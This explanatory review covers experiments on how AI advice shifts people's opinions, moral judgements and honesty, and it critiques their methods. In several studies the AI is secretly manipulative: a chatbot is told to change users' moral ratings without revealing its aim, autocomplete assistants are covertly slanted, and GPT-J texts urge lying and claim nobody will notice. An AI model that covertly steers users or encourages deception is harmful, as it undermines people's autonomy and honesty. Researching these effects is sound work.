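A writing assistant that offers to finish people's sentences may influence them less obviously than a chatbot that argues with them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to test whether such suggestions can change what people think about a public issue. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. When the writer paused, the assistant showed a suggestion in grey, which the writer could accept word by word.

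People who wrote a post about social media with an AI assistant that favoured it were about twice as likely to argue in its favour as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. An assistant that criticised social media shifted opinion by a similar amount in the other direction. People who spent four to six minutes on the post also wrote more in support of the assistant's view, so haste was only part of the explanation.

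Few participants noticed the slant. Even when the assistant contradicted their view, only 30 per cent disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

Several of the same researchers then ran a larger study, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It included two experiments with a total of 2,582 participants (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, some with an assistant that favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, the opinions of those who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its side than the opinions of those who wrote alone.

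About 30 per cent of the people with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions also shifted towards its side. These people chose to refuse, so they may have differed from the rest. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with the assistant, which would make this shift more surprising.

A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing. The list had a smaller effect than the suggestions. Participants may have skimmed it, whereas the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote. Still, the comparison suggests that arguments alone don't fully explain the effect of writing assistants.

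Williams-Ceci and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the shift in opinion, though they didn't set out to identify the mechanism. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written, because a mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinion from their own text, as they might infer someone else's. Or the suggestions may bring one side's arguments to mind more easily. The first two don't easily explain the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, unless the suggestions also influenced the sentences those people wrote themselves. *Reactive Writers* (2026) provides some support for that possibility. It found that people writing with an AI assistant spend less effort searching their memory for ideas and more on judging and elaborating the ideas the assistant presents.

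### Warnings about bias

The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether a warning helps. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance, which let them measure directly how each person's opinion changed. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some were told that the assistant was biased before they wrote, and others right after.

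Neither message reduced the shift, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions described them as reasonable and balanced. A warning can't do much if people see nothing wrong with the suggestions. Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings might have to appear beside each biased suggestion, which the researchers did not test. They also measured only short-term effects, so it is unclear whether the shift fades or builds up over months of use.

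The evidence on warnings about chatbots is mixed. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that chatbots persuade less when people see them as politically biased. An accusation of bias may work better because it gives people a reason to doubt the arguments, while people told only that an adviser wants to persuade them may still expect honest ones. That wouldn't explain why the warning about bias failed with the writing assistant. Perhaps people can discount a chatbot's argument more easily than a phrase that completes their own sentence, but no one has compared the two directly.

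### From opinion to action

A shift on a rating scale need not lead to action. Someone whose support for a petition rises from 30 to 40 out of 100 still opposes it and won't sign. Someone who goes from 70 to 80 may not sign either, because signing takes time or means handing over an email address. A shift in moral judgement may likewise leave behaviour unchanged.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both opinions and actions. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI systems tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. Participants counted as having signed only if they opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed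 by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations on a neutral topic.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures. It increased signatures by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when, where and how they would act, and 23.7 for letting the AI combine all the strategies.

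A likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from those who already had. Someone who has opposed factory farming for years needs few more facts about pigs, but may never have seen a petition. An experiment that measured only opinions would find almost no effect on this person.

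The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look. All eight strategies raised signing by fairly similar amounts, and with so few points to compare, any relationship would be hard to detect. The correlations also compare versions of the AI, not individuals, so people whose opinions changed may still have been more likely to sign.

Opinion can also move much further than behaviour. In their fourth experiment on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4, two leading models at the time, raised belief by 23 and 21 points when they argued for the theory. The share of people willing to post in its favour rose by only about nine percentage points with each model, and chance could explain both increases. When the models argued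 against the theories, the share willing to post in favour changed much more, falling by 24 points across all the models. People may worry about their reputation if they share something that turns out to be false. The posts were never published, so these figures measure only what people said they would do.

Giving money is a firmer measure. In the last of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI that explained what donations achieve gave 21 pence more on average than those who had chatted about something non-political. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and detected no remaining effect. AI advice may therefore matter more when people get it just before they act than when they got it months earlier.

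All these actions had low stakes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues note that the results may not carry over to higher-stakes decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated.

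## How AI advice changes moral judgements

Moral judgements are opinions about whether an act is right or wrong, or how wrong it is. To measure how advice affects them, researchers usually assign people at random to get one of two opposite pieces of advice about the same case, then compare the two groups' answers. Most of these studies have no group that gets no advice, so a difference between the answers doesn't show how much each piece of advice contributed.

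### A friend or a stranger

The first experiments predate ChatGPT. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, asked people in the United States to imagine choosing between a friend and a stranger. Some played a recruiter who thought the stranger was better suited to a job but felt an obligation to the friend. Others played a prosecutor deciding whose suspicious company to raid, or a health official with one place to fill on a waiting list for kidneys. An adviser told them either that favouring the friend was ethically acceptable or that it was not. They then answered by moving a slider between the friend and the stranger.

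The researchers ran three such experiments online in March 2021 and analysed the answers of 1,593 people who passed a comprehension check. The advice was always the same one-sentence verdict, but its supposed source varied. The table gives the share of people whose slider ended on the friend's side.

| Source of the advice | Adviser calls favouring the friend unacceptable | Adviser calls it acceptable |
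|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 23% | 43% |
| Algorithm imitating impartial people | 20% | 34% |
| Algorithm whose basis is unknown | 21% | 32% |
| Convicted criminal | 28% | 27% |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 15% | 36% |

People ignored advice from a convict but followed advice from an algorithm that supposedly imitated convicts, about as much as they followed advice from an impartial person. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people trust AI too much. They suggest that choosing between friendship and duty is a burden, so people welcome advice that relieves them of it and overlook reasons to doubt the source. That could explain why people followed an algorithm they knew nothing about. It doesn't explain why they followed the algorithm that imitated convicts but not the convict, whose advice would have relieved them of the burden just as well. Perhaps people thought an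 algorithm that draws on many convicts would be less biased than any one of them, or didn't consider how training data shapes an algorithm's answers.

A weakness of the comparison between the convict and the algorithm is that the researchers ran the algorithm groups first and the convict groups afterwards, instead of assigning people at random. Nearly two-thirds of those advised by the convict were men, compared with about 40 per cent of those advised by the algorithm. The result held when the researchers adjusted for sex, age and some attitudes, but the groups could have differed in other ways. The 21-point gap in the last row is more reliable, because the researchers randomly assigned the verdict each person read.

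### Contradictory advice on the trolley problem

The algorithms in those experiments were imaginary, but *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) used advice from a real chatbot. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the researchers repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers on each side.

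A week later they showed each participant one of these answers and then asked them to judge one of two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger. Some participants knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others read that it came from a moral adviser.

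The advice changed judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. According to a follow-up paper, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 63 per cent of participants approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice, compared with 25 per cent when it argued against. When the same texts were attributed to a moral adviser, the shares were 72 and 17 per cent.

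These figures come from only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, those who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The researchers had planned this exclusion in advance, so they didn't choose it to suit the result. But people who agreed with the advice may have found it easier to remember which side it took, so dropping those who got it wrong could make the advice look more influential than it was. People who skim a chatbot's answer are probably less affected by it than the 767 were.

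### Whether people notice the influence

When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without advice, 80 per cent said yes. That figure alone doesn't show that most of them were wrong. In the bridge version, approval of pushing the stranger was 38 percentage points higher among participants who read ChatGPT's advice in favour than among those who read its advice against. Suppose 44 per cent would have approved without any advice. Each kind of advice then shifted approval by 19 points. If everyone who changed their mind moved in the direction of the advice, it changed the minds of about one person in five, which is close to the 20 per cent who said they would have judged differently.

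A second analysis gives better evidence that people misjudged the influence. The researchers reconstructed the judgement each person claimed they would have made without advice, by reversing the judgement of anyone who said it would have been different. If people had known whether the advice had changed their minds, these reconstructed judgements would have been about the same whichever advice they had read. But there was a clear gap in every comparison, and in most it was about as large as the gap in the actual judgements. So although participants may have been roughly right about how many of them had changed their minds, they were wrong about which of them had done so.

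They also thought other people were easier to sway. They said in only 67 per cent of answers that the other participants would have made the same judgement without advice, and 79 per cent of people considered themselves more ethical than the rest. The pattern was similar in the earlier experiments with the friend and the stranger, where about three-quarters of participants said they would have made the same judgement anyway, but more than half thought most others would not have.

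This research is early, and the chatbot it tested has since changed a great deal. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous moral dilemmas became more utilitarian (more willing to sacrifice one person for several) from one version to the next. Newer models may therefore contradict themselves less often. That would not make their users harder to influence, and a chatbot that always gives the same advice would push everyone in the same direction. The influence also extends beyond members of the public recruited online. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study, found that moral judgements were also malleable among military cadets trained in ethical decision-making, though it too used only one dilemma.

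### A chatbot with a hidden aim

In the trolley experiment, participants only read ChatGPT's answer, and ChatGPT had no instructions to persuade them. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults talk to a chatbot that had been given a secret aim. They recruited the participants through the University of Hong Kong.

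Each participant read descriptions of eight questionable acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. Four of the conversations were about the act, and in the other four a second chatbot made small talk, for example about whether cats or dogs are better. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts once more.

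The chatbot's instructions depended on the participant's first rating. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot was to make the participant more lenient by bringing up things like the person's motives or the pressure they were under. If it was below 5, the chatbot was to make the participant stricter by stressing things like foreseeable harm. It was always instructed not to reveal its aim.

| Conversation | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
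|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argues for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Both kinds of argument moved ratings in the intended direction, and the shift remained two weeks later. Teng and colleagues report that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the change between the second and third ratings was small enough to be due to chance.

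They also conclude that participants didn't notice the influence. Their evidence is that participants rated the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that made small talk. This evidence is weak, because people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still find that person likeable and convincing.

### Regression to the mean

The main objection to this study is that ratings might have moved in the same directions without any persuasion. Someone who usually rates the manager's favouritism at about 7 might give it an 8 on the day of the experiment, and two weeks later their rating would probably be closer to 7 again. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, regression would look just like successful persuasion.

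The steady average in the small-talk group doesn't answer the objection, because falls in that group's high first ratings could have cancelled out rises in its low ones. Teng and colleagues therefore split the small-talk ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below, and compared each set with the ratings in the persuasion group that had started on the same side of 5.

Straight after the conversations, only the ratings the AI had tried to change had moved reliably. This is fairly good evidence of an immediate effect, although the effect of the push towards leniency was only just statistically significant. People could probably also remember the rating they had given five minutes earlier, which would limit regression to the mean.

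The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. Over the following two weeks, the high ratings in the small-talk group fell reliably, as regression to the mean would predict, while the persuaded ratings stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that the persuasion lasted. But the small-talk ratings were catching up, so the difference in how far the two sets had fallen since the start was shrinking. The analysis doesn't show how much of that difference remained, because it compares only consecutive ratings, not the first and last. For the low ratings, the two sets did not differ reliably over those two weeks, and few people contributed to that comparison.

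Choosing the direction of the push by coin toss would have avoided the problem, because regression would then have affected both directions equally. The chatbot chose at random only when the first rating was exactly 5. A comparison group that discussed the act with a neutral chatbot would also have helped. People who spend five minutes thinking about why a manager might promote a relative may become less certain that it is very wrong, even if nobody tries to persuade them.

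Views on punishment changed less. Overall, they shifted modestly in the chatbot's direction straight after the conversations, but this shift had disappeared two weeks later. People who had become more lenient about an act did not reliably want a milder punishment for it. Those whom the chatbot had pushed towards strictness did want more punishment, but the increase was reliable only at the two-week follow-up, when regression is hardest to rule out. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot had instructions to change ratings of immorality, not punishment, and that psychologists regard the two as distinct. Someone can come to see a teacher's act as less wrong and still think the school should discipline the teacher.

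### Deferring to advice or weighing its reasons

People might follow moral advice because its reasons convince them, or only because the adviser recommends it. Philosophers call the second response deference. It is often sensible, as when people believe a physicist about the states of matter, but many philosophers find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a priest or a friend says so. Someone who does this gains no understanding of the question, and so may be no better at judging the next one. They also need the adviser to be right, whereas people who weigh the reasons for themselves can learn from good reasons even when an unreliable adviser gives them.

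The 2025 follow-up by Krügel and colleagues tested whether advice has more influence when it comes with an argument. In May 2023, 1,269 people judged the bridge version of the trolley problem after reading advice from ChatGPT or a moral adviser. Some of them read a recommendation with an argument, and others read only the recommendation. When ChatGPT gave an argument, 70 per cent approved of pushing the stranger after advice in favour and 27 per cent after advice against. Without an argument, the shares were 77 and 23 per cent. Arguments did not make the advice more influential, whether it came from ChatGPT or the moral adviser.

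The researchers propose that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma, whoever it comes from. People may accept the recommendation first and think of reasons for it afterwards, so an argument in the advice would add little. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it, and *Justification optional*, the version published in 2026, says only that advice "might" offer an easy escape. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing people who feel torn with people who don't, since only the first group has a dilemma to escape.

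### Everyday dilemmas and absurd reasons

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used dilemmas that people might really take to a chatbot, unlike whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who will pay $300. UK participants used a slider to say what the person should do, from the most selfish answer to the most generous.

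In the first experiment, 189 people read a paragraph of advice written by GPT-4o on each of six dilemmas. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read generous advice. Whether the advice was labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from a philosopher made no detectable difference.

The second experiment tested whether people take account of how good an adviser's earlier advice was. The 490 participants answered a dilemma, then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. It gave useful answers to half of them and was instructed to give useless answers to the rest. For example, it told one person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version −33 on average and the useful one 38. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding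 advice about the dilemma, and participants answered it again.

Selfish and generous advice moved people's answers about 24 points apart after the useful chatbot and about 29 points apart after the useless one. The difference between these two gaps could be due to chance. So people who had just read absurd suggestions were still willing to take the chatbot's moral advice. Their opinion of the chatbot also recovered, from −33 to about zero, after a single reasonable answer. Jones and colleagues had found something similar, but their students never learned the right answers to the quiz questions, whereas AdviceAI's failings were obvious.

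The third experiment varied the reasons the chatbot gave. All 663 participants received selfish advice from a chatbot that had so far been useful. One group read the original paragraph, whose reasons included that the uncle would understand and that the extra $100 could go towards education. A second group read a bare recommendation, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to match the length. A third read absurd reasons, including that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

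The bare recommendation made answers about 7 points more selfish than before, and the original paragraph was not reliably more persuasive. The absurd reasons made answers about 7 points more generous than before. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks badly wrong. They had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, and they recommend caution about that result. Akbulut and colleagues later summarised the finding as low adoption of badly justified advice, but the experiment measured the average change in answers, not how many people adopted the advice.

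People may not have been simply deferring. The supposedly good reasons may not have been very good. In the first experiment, participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at only 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the generous advice, and the third experiment used only selfish advice. Better arguments might have changed people's answers more. The reasons may also have been too obvious to matter, since anyone can see that $300 is more than $200. However, people who read the original paragraph were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink their answer, yet their answers moved no further than those of people who had read no reasons.

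The third experiment had no group that answered twice without advice, so part of the 7-point shift after the bare recommendation could have happened anyway, as people moved back from generous first answers. The bridge experiment is better evidence that a bare recommendation can change judgements, because it compared opposite recommendations.

It also matters how bad the bad reasons were. One paragraph cited fortune-telling squirrels, and almost anyone would notice that something is wrong with that advice. Chatbots are more likely to give reasons that sound sensible but are mistaken or one-sided, and Landes and colleagues didn't test those. In the political experiments, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People may be able to reject nonsense but still miss a poor argument that is well written.

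### Choosing an adviser by its reasons

In these experiments the researchers chose the advice people received, but outside the laboratory people can choose whom to ask. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied that choice with 121 people in the US and UK. A questionnaire first measured what each person valued, such as caring for others or achieving success. Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers, and said which adviser they would want to ask.

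One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a presentation for work. The researchers assumed that someone who valued caring for others above achievement would prefer to go. The first adviser recommended going because it would show the friend that the person cared. The second also recommended going, but because it would be good for the person's reputation. The third recommended staying at home because a friendship lasts longer if the person doesn't overextend themselves.

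In 40 per cent of cases, participants chose the third kind of adviser, which shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They chose the adviser that shared both their values and their decision in 31 per cent of cases, and the one that shared only their decision in 29 per cent. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative, as long as it appeals to something they care about.

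This is not quite a preference for shared reasons. The first two advisers recommended the same decision and differed only in their reasons, yet people chose them about equally often. No adviser recommended the opposite decision for reasons the participant didn't share, so it is hard to tell whether people liked the third adviser for its values or just for disagreeing with the other two. The researchers also inferred the preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it. Someone who values friendship may still have wanted to stay at home and work, and the third adviser was the one that agreed with that choice.

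The preference faded when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as deciding how to respond to an apology or which job candidates to shortlist. They declined all three AI advisers in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult, and in 38 per cent of choices about whom to let act for them.

These results are compatible with the other two studies. Krügel and colleagues and Landes and colleagues both found that adding ordinary reasons to a recommendation makes little difference to how far people follow it. Only Landes and colleagues also tested absurd reasons. Park and colleagues measured which adviser people would ask, not whether the advice changed their minds, and reasons could well matter more for choosing an adviser than for following one. In the third experiment by Landes and colleagues, people rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and said they were more willing to follow its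 advice when it gave good reasons than when it gave none, but their answers moved no further. An adviser that gives good reasons may therefore attract more users without influencing each of them more.

The findings are harder to reconcile with research outside morality. In the political experiments, facts and evidence persuaded people most, and in Jones and colleagues' study, a conversation arguing for a wrong answer changed far more students' minds than a one-line message naming it. One possible explanation is that those arguments contained information people didn't have, whereas someone deciding whether to keep a promise to an uncle already knows the relevant facts. Another is that the students were very sure of their first answers and needed a reason to give them up. The moral experiments also used short written advice that people couldn't reply to. Nobody has yet compared a bare moral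 recommendation with a full conversation about the same dilemma.

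## The experiment on AI advice and lying for money

In the die-roll experiment by Leib and colleagues, published in *The Economic Journal*, participants could earn up to £3 by lying, whereas people who gave an opinion on the trolley problem or the sale of a laptop had no money at stake. Some participants had just read advice to lie. The experiment is still the most direct evidence on whether AI advice makes people dishonest.

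### How the researchers produced the advice

Leib and colleagues first recruited 367 people online to write advice for later participants. They randomly assigned each adviser to write either honesty-promoting advice, which urges the advisee to report the true roll, or dishonesty-promoting advice, which urges a higher number. Advisers promoting honesty could earn £3 if an advisee read their text and reported truthfully, while those promoting dishonesty could earn the same amount if the advisee reported a six.

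The researchers tested only four of the texts to decide these bonuses. The four advisees saw their roll on a computer screen because the researchers couldn't have checked a private roll.

Advisers had to write at least 50 words about what to report, without naming any number or mentioning their own bonus. The experiment banned numbers because GPT-J writes by predicting the next word, and after training on advice full of numbers it might have inserted random ones into its own texts.

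Next, the researchers trained GPT-J on each type of human advice separately and generated 302 new texts. They saved the model at five stages of training and used the fourth, because too little training would have produced gibberish and too much, near copies of the originals.

Human and AI texts then went through the same screening. The researchers dropped texts longer than 100 words and randomly picked 100 of each kind. Two coders who knew nothing about the experimental groups checked whether each text was coherent, gave clear advice and followed the rules. About 79 per cent of the AI texts passed, compared with 57 per cent of the human texts promoting honesty and 65 per cent of those promoting dishonesty. The researchers then randomly picked 20 of each kind, 80 in total, from the texts that passed and had a decent grammar score.

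This procedure made the human and AI texts as similar as possible, which is useful for testing whether people care who wrote the advice. It shows much less about whether AI systems are better or worse than people at persuading others to lie, because GPT-J was imitating human advisers who had a financial reason to be convincing, and the researchers had removed its worst outputs.

The preprint by Leib and colleagues includes all the texts, and many are crude. Twelve of the 20 AI texts promoting dishonesty assured the advisee that nobody would see the number, notice the lie or catch them. One recommended reporting "the highest number you see" and called this fair to everyone. Some honesty-promoting texts made false claims. One AI text said that the computer could see everything, and a human adviser wrote that it knew what the advisee had rolled. The advisees had just read that they would roll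 in private.

### What the advisees did

Another 1,817 people did the die-roll task, in nine groups of 185 to 225. The baseline group got no advice. The other eight covered every combination of whether the advice promoted honesty or dishonesty, whether it came from a person or an AI, and whether participants were told the source. Those who weren't told knew that the advice was equally likely to come from a person or an AI.

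The table shows the baseline and the four undisclosed groups. The last column uses the formula for the die-roll task to estimate how many of the people who rolled lower than a six reported a six.

| Advice | Average report | Sixes reported | Lower rollers who reported a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% | 5% |
| AI, honesty-promoting | 4.00 | 21.9% | 6% |
| Human, honesty-promoting | 3.92 | 19.3% | 3% |
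| AI, dishonesty-promoting | 4.59 | 32.4% | 19% |
| Human, dishonesty-promoting | 4.58 | 38.9% | 27% |

These averages come from the preprint, which cuts them off after two decimals. The journal version rounds them, so they are 0.01 higher there.

Some people lied in every group, including those advised to be honest. But AI advice promoting dishonesty raised the average report by 0.61 points over the baseline (95 per cent interval 0.32 to 0.89), an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. AI advice promoting honesty barely changed the average.

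Human advice had much the same effects. The two groups that read advice promoting dishonesty had nearly identical averages, although more people reported a six after human advice. That difference may have arisen because AI advice led to more partial lies, such as reporting a two as a five, but it could also be due to chance.

### Whether the source mattered

After reporting their roll, people in the undisclosed groups guessed whether a human or an AI had written their advice. The researchers offered £1 to 20 people, drawn at random, if they guessed correctly. Of 803 people, 401 were right, about what chance would produce.

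Leib and colleagues also report that when people guessed whether AI or a human had written a text, they were right for 57 per cent of AI texts (above chance) and 43 per cent of human texts (below chance). They guessed "AI" about 57 per cent of the time for both kinds of text, so their higher score on AI texts doesn't mean that they could recognise AI writing.

Telling people the source of the advice made no detectable difference either. Those who knew that their advice promoting dishonesty came from an AI reported 4.61 on average, compared with 4.59 for those who weren't told the source. The disclosure described the AI as an algorithm that predicts the next word in a sentence, much like predictive text on a phone.

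People in the undisclosed groups knew that the adviser might be an AI, so this comparison can't show what happens when someone mistakes an AI for a human and then learns the truth. Comparing the two disclosed groups partly addresses this limitation. People who knew that an AI had recommended lying reported about as much as people who knew that a human had, with both averages close to 4.6.

The experiment can't rule out smaller differences. In the undisclosed groups, the interval for the difference between human and AI advice to lie ran from −0.29 to 0.28 points, so either could have been more effective by nearly half the total effect of 0.61. The interval for disclosure is consistent with a reduction of up to about 0.25 points, or roughly 40 per cent of the effect. In a Bayesian analysis, the reports were at least ten times more likely if only the type of advice mattered than if the source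 or disclosure also did. This is good evidence that disclosure isn't an effective remedy in this task, but a modest benefit remains possible.

### Why "15 per cent more likely to lie" is wrong

According to the technology news site TechRound, the experiment showed that people are 15 per cent more likely to lie when AI encourages them to. The European's *AI found to make people 15% more likely to lie, study warns* has the same claim in its headline. The figure actually refers to the average report, which rose from 3.98 to 4.59:

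(4.59 − 3.98) ÷ 3.98 = 0.15.

The percentage rise in the average report doesn't measure how much more likely people were to lie, because honest people would average 3.5, which accounts for most of the baseline's 3.98. If everyone who read the advice had reported a six, everyone who hadn't rolled a six would have lied, but the average would have risen by only 51 per cent. A newspaper using the same calculation would then have reported that AI made people "51 per cent more likely to lie".

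Subtracting 3.5, the average expected from an honest group, gives a more informative comparison. Without advice, people reported an average of 0.48 points above that figure. After AI advice that promoted dishonesty, they reported 1.09 points above it, so by this measure the amount of lying more than doubled. On Abeler and colleagues' scale, which runs from 0 for honesty to 1, it rose from 0.19 to 0.44.

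The share of lower rollers who claimed a six rose nearly fourfold from a baseline of 5 per cent. That ratio is unreliable because the baseline is so low that a few more or fewer lucky rolls would change the ratio greatly. The difference of 14 percentage points is more stable.

Both articles also suggest that knowing the advice came from AI made some people feel less guilty. The preprint does not support this. Guilt was low throughout, averaging 8 out of 100 without advice and 11 after advice promoting dishonesty. The preprint reports only one test of guilt that involves disclosure, and it found no effect.

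### Why advice to be honest had no effect

Leib and colleagues conclude that AI advice can corrupt people but fails to make them more honest. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger, partly because honesty-promoting advice had less room to change reports. The average report could rise 2.02 points from the baseline of 3.98 if everyone claimed a six, but could fall only 0.48 points if everyone reported honestly.

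Dishonesty-promoting advice moved the average about 30 per cent of the way to its maximum. If honesty-promoting advice had moved it 30 per cent of the way to 3.5, the average would have fallen by about 0.15 points, which the experiment could easily have missed. The interval for honesty-promoting AI advice ran from a fall of 0.28 points to a rise of 0.31, which includes a reduction in lying of more than half.

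The quality of the texts may also have mattered. Only people tempted to lie needed persuading, and they would have known that warnings about an all-seeing computer were false. Better arguments might have worked, such as an explanation of how false reports damage research. A few texts did mention the research, but 20 short texts of mixed quality are a poor test of how well advice can encourage honesty.

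### When advisers profit from the same lies

The researchers paid advisers for dishonest advice only if the advisee reported a six, which could have made the advice unusually one-sided. To address this, Leib and colleagues ran four more groups, with 793 participants, at the same time as the others. The 207 new advisers earned the same amount as their advisee, so if the advisee reported a four, for example, both got £2. These advisers were free to recommend honesty or lying, and the researchers trained GPT-J on the new texts.

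After screening, 16 of the 20 human texts and 11 of the 20 AI texts promoted dishonesty. The human texts led to average reports of 4.57 with the source undisclosed and 4.47 with it disclosed, while the AI texts led to averages of 4.25 and 4.56. All four averages were above the baseline of 3.98, though the increase to 4.25 could be due to chance.

These results are close to what we would expect from the main experiment. If a dishonesty-promoting text adds 0.61 points and an honesty-promoting one adds nothing, a mixture with 11 dishonesty-promoting texts in 20 should add about 0.34 points, and one with 16 in 20 about 0.49. The actual increases, averaged over the disclosed and undisclosed groups, were 0.42 and 0.54. The effect therefore doesn't depend on paying advisers only for sixes.

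The two AI groups read the same 20 texts, but the group that knew its adviser was an AI averaged 0.31 points higher. Chance is a more likely explanation than this knowledge making people lie more, because nothing similar happened in the main experiment. Groups of about 200 people can differ this much when everyone rolls a die only once.

### The earlier experiment with GPT-2

The same team had already run a similar experiment in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), using advice from GPT-2, an OpenAI model that is weaker and much smaller than GPT-J. They recruited 395 advisers and another 1,572 people to do the task.

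In this version, participants worked in pairs. The first person rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second person saw that report, then rolled another die in private and reported a number. They earned money only if their reported numbers matched, from 50 cents each for a pair of ones to $3 each for a pair of sixes. Only the first person read advice.

First movers reported 4.22 on average both without advice and after honesty-promoting AI advice, and 4.99 after dishonesty-promoting AI advice. The excess over the 3.5 expected from honest reporting again roughly doubled, from 0.72 to 1.49 points. Human advice had a similar effect, and disclosing the source made no detectable difference.

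This makes it much less likely that the later result was a fluke. The two experiments had different participants, advice, models and versions of the task. But they had the same lead researchers and very similar designs, so an unnoticed flaw in the approach could have affected both.

The 2021 experiment is also slightly better evidence that honesty-promoting advice really is weaker. Dishonesty-promoting advice moved reports 43 per cent of the way to the maximum. Equally effective honesty-promoting advice would have lowered the average report by about 0.31 points, but the average didn't fall.

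The effect was no smaller with the weaker model, at 0.77 points compared with 0.61. This may mean that people don't need especially persuasive writing to follow advice that earns them money. But the tasks differed, because in the paired version a high report could also earn money for the other person, which may have made lying easier to excuse.

### How far the result reaches

The stakes were small. Reporting a six instead of a two added £2 to the possible payment, but only one participant in ten received it, so the lie was worth 20 pence on average. Larger sums might tempt people more, or make them more careful. Abeler and colleagues found that the size of the payment barely affects how much people lie, but the people they studied received no advice. Nobody knows whether a sentence or two from a chatbot would influence someone deciding whether to hide £5,000 of income from the tax authorities.

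The researchers supplied the money, and one AI text told advisees that they weren't hurting anyone. Someone cheating a customer or a colleague would find that harder to believe. Leib and colleagues mention software that analyses sales calls and advises staff on how to sell more, and they worry that it could learn that deceiving customers is profitable. Their experiment makes this worry reasonable by showing that people will follow advice to lie when no particular person seems to lose, but it doesn't show how salespeople would respond.

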